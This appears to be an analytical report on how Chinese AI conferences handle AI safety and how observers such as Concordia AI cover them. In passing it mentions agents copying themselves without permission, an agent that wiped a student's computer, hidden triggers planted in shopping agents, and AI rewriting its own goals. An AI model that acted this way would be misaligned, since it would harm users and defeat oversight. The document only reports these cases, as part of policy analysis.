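The BAAI Conference had a forum on AI safety and alignment by June 2023, two years before WAIC's safety plenary. Longport's *2023 Beijing Intelligence Conference* (2023) lists a speech on 10 June by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, his first to a Chinese audience; a dialogue between Yao and Stuart Russell of Berkeley; and a closing speech by Hinton. Altman predicted that AI would surpass human expertise in almost every field within a decade, according to Science and Technology Daily's *AI Regulation Needs Global Commitment* (2023). Russell was most worried about what looked like unconstrained competition between technology companies, as Wallstreetcn's *"Turing Award winner" Yao Qizhi talks with Stuart Russell* (2023) reports.

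Risk was also a theme of the wider conference that year. China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference* lists researchers from DeepMind and Anthropic among the guests. It also lists a deputy science minister at the opening, though the government was not the main draw.

A panel at the 2024 conference may have had more effect. In response to comments by Max Tegmark, a prominent AI safety advocate in the United States, several Chinese panellists expressed enthusiasm for a Chinese safety institute. Singer and colleagues had found no immediate sign of such plans before then. CnAISDA launched eight months later with BAAI among its members. The panel may not have caused this, since other groups in Beijing and Shanghai were soon competing to become the national institute, but it shows that researchers were discussing the idea publicly at an early stage.

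It is harder to tell how much room the 2025 and 2026 conferences gave to safety. *AI进化加速 智能体迎来应用落地期* (郑, 2026) describes four agents that BAAI launched at the 2026 opening, including one that helps diagnose heart disease from scans and another that carries out research. In March 2025, the United States put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts American trade with it. AI Frontiers expected this to discourage exchanges with Americans, but speakers from American companies and universities still took part in 2026.

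The BAAI Conference's strengths and weaknesses on safety both come from being hosted by a research institute. BAAI can build a session around a few scientists it wants to hear, without the diplomacy of WAIC or the open call for proposals that CNCC uses to fill many of its forums. This let it put Altman, Hinton and Russell on one programme when public interest in ChatGPT was at its height. But BAAI can't commit the government or the profession to anything, and its own models and agents draw attention away from safety.

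### Three other forums

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator, organises the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen each November. A safety report released there therefore has a good chance of reaching the people who write the rules. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* (2025) describes one such report from that year, by about 40 experts led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. They considered risks as serious as threats to human survival, and proposed a UN-centred system of shared tests, early warnings and emergency protocols that could halt a model's deployment. The official summaries of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI.

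The conference released a successor report at its 2026 meeting, according to 夏 (2026), in *2026年世界互联网大会乌镇峰会成果丰硕*. Staff from Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and the model developer MiniMax joined discussions of the outline in March, and the World Internet Conference plans to make the reports annual. This time, speakers also discussed safety at the main forum. Liu Dayiheng, who leads work on Alibaba's Qwen language models, said that a developer can't recall an open model after release and that others may get around its safeguards. Gao Xi of DeepSeek said that colleagues were limiting some capabilities of their open models, according to 光明网's *从"系好安全带"到"以人为本"* (2026). *让AI走向开放，让治理跟上发展* (龚, 王, 崔 and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fu Hongyu of Alibaba's research arm raised the older concern with content, naming the accuracy and values of AI-generated content as a prominent problem.

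The AI Industry Alliance works more directly with companies. Its safety governance committee scheduled a seminar on agents for 17 June 2026, according to GMT8 Press' *The AI Security Governance Seminar in the Era of Intelligent Agents* (2026). CAICT has collected 43 examples of how signatories carry out the alliance's safety commitments, but Concordia AI found the examples generic. CAICT's own tests are more informative. In November 2025 it published results for 15 open coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI, and rated two of them high-risk. Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. In the accompanying report, CAICT gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it considered the risk very severe but unlikely in the near term.

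The Inclusion Conference on the Bund in Shanghai held a forum on agent safety on 9 September 2026, six weeks before CNCC. Ant Group was one of the organisers, and two of the later CNCC speakers took part. Ren Kui said that AI can go from finding a vulnerability to completing an attack in as little as 27 seconds, far faster than people can repair it. Ant's Wei Tao compared such attacks to an acute illness and an agent's small errors to a chronic one. He said that even a 2% error rate builds up over time. If the errors were independent and uncorrected, an agent would make 50 decisions without a mistake only about 36% of the time. 张 reports that the forum also launched work on two industry-association standards, one for agents' identity and authorisation and one for their security while running.

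### Outputs and speakers compared

| | WAIC | BAAI Conference | Other forums | CNCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy declarations | Shanghai Declaration, 2024; Action Plan, 2025 | | Wuzhen initiative on open AI, 2026 | |
| Company commitments | revised version, 2025 | | AI Industry Alliance's first version, 2024 | |
| Tests of models | 18 models, 2025; monitor of over 80, 2026 | | CAICT's 15 coding models, 2025 | |
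| Expert statements and reports | Shanghai Consensus, signed nearby, 2025; draft on emergency response, 2026 | | Wuzhen frontier risk reports, 2025 and 2026 | reports on generated content and on agents, 2025 |
| Technical standards | | | two begun at the Bund conference, 2026 | |
| Talks and debates | Zheng, 2025; Xiong and Gao Xinbo, 2026 | Yao and Russell, 2023; Tegmark's panel, 2024 | Ren and Wei, 2026 | plenary on agents, 2026 |

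The table is skewed towards WAIC, whose safety events have had far more coverage than those of any other forum, and an empty cell may only mean that an output attracted no attention. The table also doesn't show that the number of WAIC forums on safety and governance barely changed, from 15 in 2024 to 16 in 2025 by Concordia AI's count. The subject's official standing did rise in 2025, with its own plenary and a government-backed organiser.

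The speakers who recur at these events form two fairly separate groups. Yao, Hinton and Russell all spoke at the BAAI Conference in 2023 and at WAIC in 2025, and signed the Shanghai Consensus. Zeng Yi has spoken at WAIC and co-led the first Wuzhen report. All four have warned about AI systems that people might fail to control. Ren Kui and Wei Tao, who appeared at the Bund conference and then at CNCC, are security specialists and talk mostly about attacks on or by agents.

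A few people and institutions take part in both WAIC and CCF events. Yang Yaodong of Peking University raised self-replicating and self-improving AI at Concordia AI's WAIC forum in 2024, and later spoke about alignment at CCF's Xiuhu meeting. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, attends WAIC every year, and its scientist Hu Xia spoke at CNCC in 2026. Some other speakers in CNCC's themed forums probably have similar links, but the press never mentioned most of the speakers in those forums.

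## How Concordia AI and other observers cover these conferences

Readers outside China who want to follow AI safety there depend on a handful of English-language observers. The most systematic is Concordia AI, which published a *State of AI Safety in China* report every year from 2023 to 2026 and also writes a newsletter. CNCC does not appear in the searchable text of the 2024 report or in the newsletter issue that followed the 2025 congress. But those two texts contain almost nothing about WAIC or the BAAI Conference either, so we can infer less from CNCC's absence than if they had covered the other two in detail.

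### How the reports are built

The first edition of *The State of AI Safety in China*, about 160 pages long, came out on 23 October 2023, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*. Its executive summary, which the forum post *New report on the state of AI safety in China* reproduces, lists six areas: domestic governance, international governance, technical research, expert views, companies' self-governance and public opinion. The second edition (Zhou, Ng and Tse, 2024) covers the same six in 107 slides. Conferences are not one of the areas, so the report includes an event only if something relevant to one of the six happened there.

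The method for papers is the most exact. Zhou, Ng and Tse collected papers and preprints from April 2023 to May 2024 with substantial contributions from Chinese authors. They kept only those about frontier models, mainly large models and AI for science, and acknowledge that this leaves out many safety papers on smaller models. They then took the last two or three names on each paper, assuming that these people had guided the research. They counted a group as "key" if one of its members was among those last names on at least three papers. Eleven groups qualified, most of them at universities.

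By this count, Chinese researchers averaged nearly 15 frontier safety papers a month in the half-year before the 2024 report, up from 6 a month in the seven months before that. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) cites later Concordia AI counts of about 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026. The earlier figures are averages, the later ones are for single months, and the criteria may have changed, but these differences are unlikely to account for the whole increase.

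There is no comparable rule for who counts as an expert. In practice, Zhou, Ng and Tse favour people with influence on policy and pay attention to where those people speak. They found that warnings about frontier AI, which used to come up at leading AI conferences, had begun to reach venues for officials. Their examples are two articles by Gao Wen, who had briefed Xi Jinping on AI in 2018, and a speech by Zhu Songchun to delegates of the top national political advisory body. Gao's articles appeared in newspapers under the Central Party School and the Party's publicity department.

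They do systematically track one kind of event, unofficial and semi-official dialogues between China and Western countries. Their database lists eight such dialogues on AI since 2022, two of them on frontier safety. CNCC's meetings with foreign computing societies would not qualify, since they dealt with matters such as professional certification.

Concordia AI released the 2025 edition of its report, which covers May 2024 to June 2025, at WAIC. The 2026 edition came out with an interactive companion website on 14 July, three days before that year's WAIC. On this schedule, the next report appears about nine months after an October congress.

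### Searching the texts for CNCC

The table gives the results of a search for "CNCC", "China Computer Federation", "CCF" and 中国计算机大会, with mentions of the two other conferences for comparison. It includes issue #23 of Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*, which followed the 2025 congress, and the titles and subtitles of the posts the newsletter published between late May and the end of October 2026.

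| Text | CNCC or CCF | WAIC | BAAI Conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 report, executive summary | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2024 report, full text | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Newsletter issue 23, full text | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 newsletter posts of 2026, titles and subtitles | 0 | 3 posts, and a fourth that alludes to it | 0 |

These sources are two complete texts, one summary and a list of headlines, so Concordia AI may still have mentioned CNCC in the body of the 2023 report, in the 2025 and 2026 editions, on the companion website or in other newsletters.

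The 2023 summary comes closest to ranking the conferences, calling WAIC and the BAAI Conference China's "top two AI conferences". It uses them to gauge opinion, noting that frontier risk was not yet a common enough subject in 2020 to get its own session at either, but was discussed in depth at the BAAI Conference in 2023. CNCC may be missing from the ranking because it covers all of computing rather than AI alone.

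The number of mentions overstates how much the 2024 report covers these conferences. WAIC appears twice, once because Premier Li Qiang had invited foreigners to attend it and once in a list of abbreviations. The BAAI Conference appears only in a list of Concordia AI's own activities, as the venue for a full-day forum on safety and alignment that it co-hosted in June 2023.

Timing explains some of this, because the 2024 report covers October 2023 to May 2024, when neither WAIC nor the BAAI Conference took place. CNCC probably fell within that period, if the 2023 congress met in late October as the last two did. The International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum certainly did, and Concordia AI chaired a session on frontier safety there on 9 December 2023. Concordia AI called that forum arguably the most significant Chinese AI conference on governance, yet the 2024 report doesn't name it.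 Since Concordia AI left out a conference that it rated so highly and had helped to run, the omission of CNCC is poor evidence that it considered the congress and judged it unimportant.

### The newsletter after CNCC 2025 and CNCC 2026

A newsletter is a fairer test than an annual report, because it picks up smaller events soon after they happen. Issue 23 covers news up to the first days of November 2025, about a week after the Harbin congress closed. Its section on expert views has three items:

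- an article in the journal *Science* on Chinese AI regulation, by legal scholars and company staff
- an interview with Li Yan of a national security think tank, who warned about loss of control
- an essay on AI and cyberattacks by Han Honggui, dean of computer science at Beijing University of Technology

Han is the sort of person who might speak at CNCC, and his essay covers subjects that the congress also takes up, such as attackers who poison a model's training data. Concordia AI says the essay stood out because it was technically sophisticated and appeared in *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Central Party School. A CNCC talk could be just as sophisticated, but it would not have the second distinction of appearing in that newspaper.

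The Harbin congress had also produced a report on the development and safety of agents. Concordia AI did not mention it in Issue 23 of its newsletter, although that issue summarises a paper on whether agents copy themselves without permission. The next issue covered the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen for its expert report on frontier risks, so Concordia AI does not ignore conferences outside WAIC's season. The Wuzhen report dealt directly with Concordia AI's main subject and came from an event that a regulator organises.

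The second test is less complete. Brief 31 appeared on 29 October 2026, five days after the Chengdu congress ended. Its title and subtitle list three subjects: new Chinese export controls on AI, limits the Kimi model's developers had placed on its use in cyberattacks, and AI's effect on employment. CNCC was therefore at most a minor item, even though that year's congress had a plenary on agent security.

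Concordia AI's coverage of WAIC in July and August 2026 included a post on Xi's attendance, a special edition on safety news, a summary of its own forum and an update on its risk monitor, whose version 2.0 it had launched there. Neither CNCC nor the BAAI Conference, which took place in June, appears in any of the 12 headlines.

Even at WAIC, most sessions go unreported. The 2025 special edition concentrates on the main forum and two plenaries, which Concordia AI considered especially authoritative. From the main forum, Concordia AI highlighted speakers who had not been vocal about safety before. It left out most of that year's smaller forums on safety and governance for lack of space. An ordinary themed forum at CNCC competes for coverage with these smaller forums rather than with the premier's speech.

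### Other observers

Other observers' selection rules also make coverage of CNCC unlikely, although some issue or report may still have mentioned it. The China AI Bulletin, a newsletter, lists five areas of coverage: frontier developers, technical safety publications, international governance, domestic governance, and export controls and economic policy. A CNCC speaker's published paper could qualify, but a panel discussion doesn't clearly fit any of these areas.

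Readers' votes help decide what appears in ChinAI, a newsletter of translations by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. Readers chose CAICT as the subject of *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. An earlier issue, *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, also featured the institute's work and pointed readers to an open discussion among the heads of AI teams at four Chinese companies. ChinAI therefore doesn't exclude discussions, but Ding needs a text to translate, and CNCC's panels have produced few.

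Other observers study institutions. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, covers bodies that do the work of a government safety institute. It includes the Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose stated focus is not safety, because the laboratory has built widely used tests for models. CCF is a much less natural candidate because it publishes papers and holds meetings. The study of CnAISDA by Singer and colleagues, published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), is narrower. Carnegie presents the network as evidence of how China discusses catastrophic risks from frontier AI. A professional society's congress would matter to that study only if CnAISDA's members had used the congress for the network's business.

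Observers who write about whole conferences have mostly chosen politically newsworthy ones. DigiChina gathered specialists to comment on WAIC 2026 because Xi was giving the keynote and tension with the United States was rising. The Asia Society's contributors travelled to Shanghai, and their editors explained that AI governance might come up at a Trump–Xi summit in September. China Policy, by contrast, was interested in the 2023 BAAI Conference because of its impressive line-up and particular focus on risks and ethics.

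These observers are not independent of each other. Paul Triolo, who reported from WAIC for the Asia Society, and Samm Sacks, who did so for DigiChina, had both been on Concordia AI's panel on its 2025 report. The Carnegie Endowment co-hosted a workshop with Concordia AI on the sidelines of WAIC 2025. Their accounts of WAIC therefore come partly from one small community whose members meet there.

### Why CNCC gets so little attention

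None of these observers gives a reason for leaving CNCC out, so any explanation is an inference.

The focus on frontier risk probably explains much of why an observer might skip most of the congress, but not why one would skip all of it. Zhou, Ng and Tse deliberately cover AI safety and leave out most of AI security, although *anquan* means both. They exclude data security and the protection of model weights (the files that make up a trained model), but include the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and models' resistance to attack. By these rules, Yu Rui's discussion of digital identities for agents at the 2026 plenary would be out of scope. Wei Tao's discussion of how easily agents are misled would be in scope, since the 2024 report describes an experiment that planted hidden triggers in shopping agents. The "four no's", which include a ban on an AI rewriting its own goals, would clearly qualify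 too.

A lack of policy outputs seems about as important. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* covers agent safety because a national standards body had listed it as a priority for 2026. Unlike most talks, a standard can change what companies do. But Concordia AI covers some talks too. *AI Safety in China #17* covered remarks by a member of one of China's national academies, a former cybersecurity official, on the need for more technical safety research. CNCC 2026 advertised 12 speakers of that academic rank, so a talk there could also be covered if one of them said something new about frontier risk.

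Language is a weaker explanation than it seems, because Concordia AI works in Beijing and both it and Ding regularly read Chinese sources. Language may still matter indirectly, through the audience. In a conversation published by the Carnegie Council, Concordia AI said it wrote its first report for international readers while British policymakers were debating whether to invite China to the first AI safety summit. Those readers wanted to know what China's government and leading scientists might agree to, and a Chinese-language panel on how banks should authenticate agents would not have helped them much.

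Concordia AI also takes part in the events it describes. It hosted forums at WAIC in 2024, 2025 and 2026, and has used the conference to release reports and tools. Zhou, Ng and Tse disclose that the organisation hosts forums, advises on policy and has taken consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. They add that none of the paid work was related to the report and that no government funds them. Because Concordia AI is already at WAIC, it can report on the conference with little extra effort, and it has an obvious interest in the standing of a conference where it launches its work.

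This bias is probably real but small. Concordia AI had already ranked WAIC among the top two in October 2023, before the first of those three forums, and observers with no forum to promote also went to hear Xi. Concordia AI's role as a host more likely explains why WAIC gets four posts in a summer than why CNCC gets none.

### Whether CCF resembles the industry associations

In the 2024 report, Zhou, Ng and Tse found that several influential industry associations had set up projects on AI safety and security, but worked mainly on content and data security. The finding doesn't name CCF and chiefly concerns two other bodies, the AI Industry Alliance and the Cyber Security Association of China. Four central government departments oversee the Alliance, whose first safety benchmark tested mostly for content and data problems, with a small part on whether a model demands rights or shows hostility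 to humanity. The Cyber Security Association comes under the country's internet regulator and had been compiling approved training text.

CCF fits this description only in part. It takes no government funding, so it has less reason to organise its work around regulators' rules on content. One of the two reports released in Harbin does fit, since it was about evaluating generated content, but speakers at the Chengdu plenary spent most of their time on what agents do with tools, permissions and other people's data. Like the two associations, CCF treats frontier risk as a side issue, though it comes to the subject from ordinary computer security rather than content control.

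The judgement is also more than two years old, and the alliance's company commitments of December 2024 did include frontier safety research. Even the 2024 report presents the alliance's safety committee as the more active of the two on frontier safety. Concordia AI was by then a deputy chief expert of that committee. The report mentions this role among Concordia AI's activities, but not beside the favourable assessment, where readers would need it.

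### Whether counting papers makes up for it

Concordia AI's reports arguably have less need to cover CNCC because they already include work by some speakers at CCF events. The 2024 report covers alignment papers by Yang Yaodong, who later spoke at CCF's Xiuhu meeting. It also covers the plans of Tang Jie, an invited speaker in Chengdu, to keep very advanced AI aligned with human values at the model developer Zhipu. Of the 13 technical papers in issue 23, nine had authors from Zhejiang University, Tsinghua or the Shanghai AI Laboratory, where Ren Kui, Xu Ke and Hu Xia work. These are large institutions and the papers may well be by other people, but Concordia AI is clearly not overlooking the places where CNCC's safety speakers work.

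The reply works for research but much less well for everything else. Xu's story of an agent that wiped a student's computer is useful evidence about how agents fail, but it would enter the count only if someone wrote it up. Security chiefs at Ant and Huawei may never publish what they told the congress. The "four no's" are a policy proposal that isn't based on an experiment. A count of papers on frontier models covers only people who have already chosen to study the subject, so it can't show whether their colleagues in databases or networking take the subject seriously.

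Concordia AI's reports have one section on experts, who are a small and influential group, and another on public opinion, which relies on polls that Zhou, Ng and Tse themselves consider poor. In one of these, by the news outlet The Paper in March 2024, 63% of respondents agreed that AI's development might lead to loss of control, but the term was not clearly defined and more than two-thirds of the sample were under 35. The more than ten thousand people who attend CNCC fall between these two groups, since they know more about computers than the public and have less influence than the experts. Concordia AI already counts the safety forums in WAIC's programme. Doing the same each year for CNCC's 167 themed forums would be an easy first measure of how much interest the wider profession takes in AI risk.
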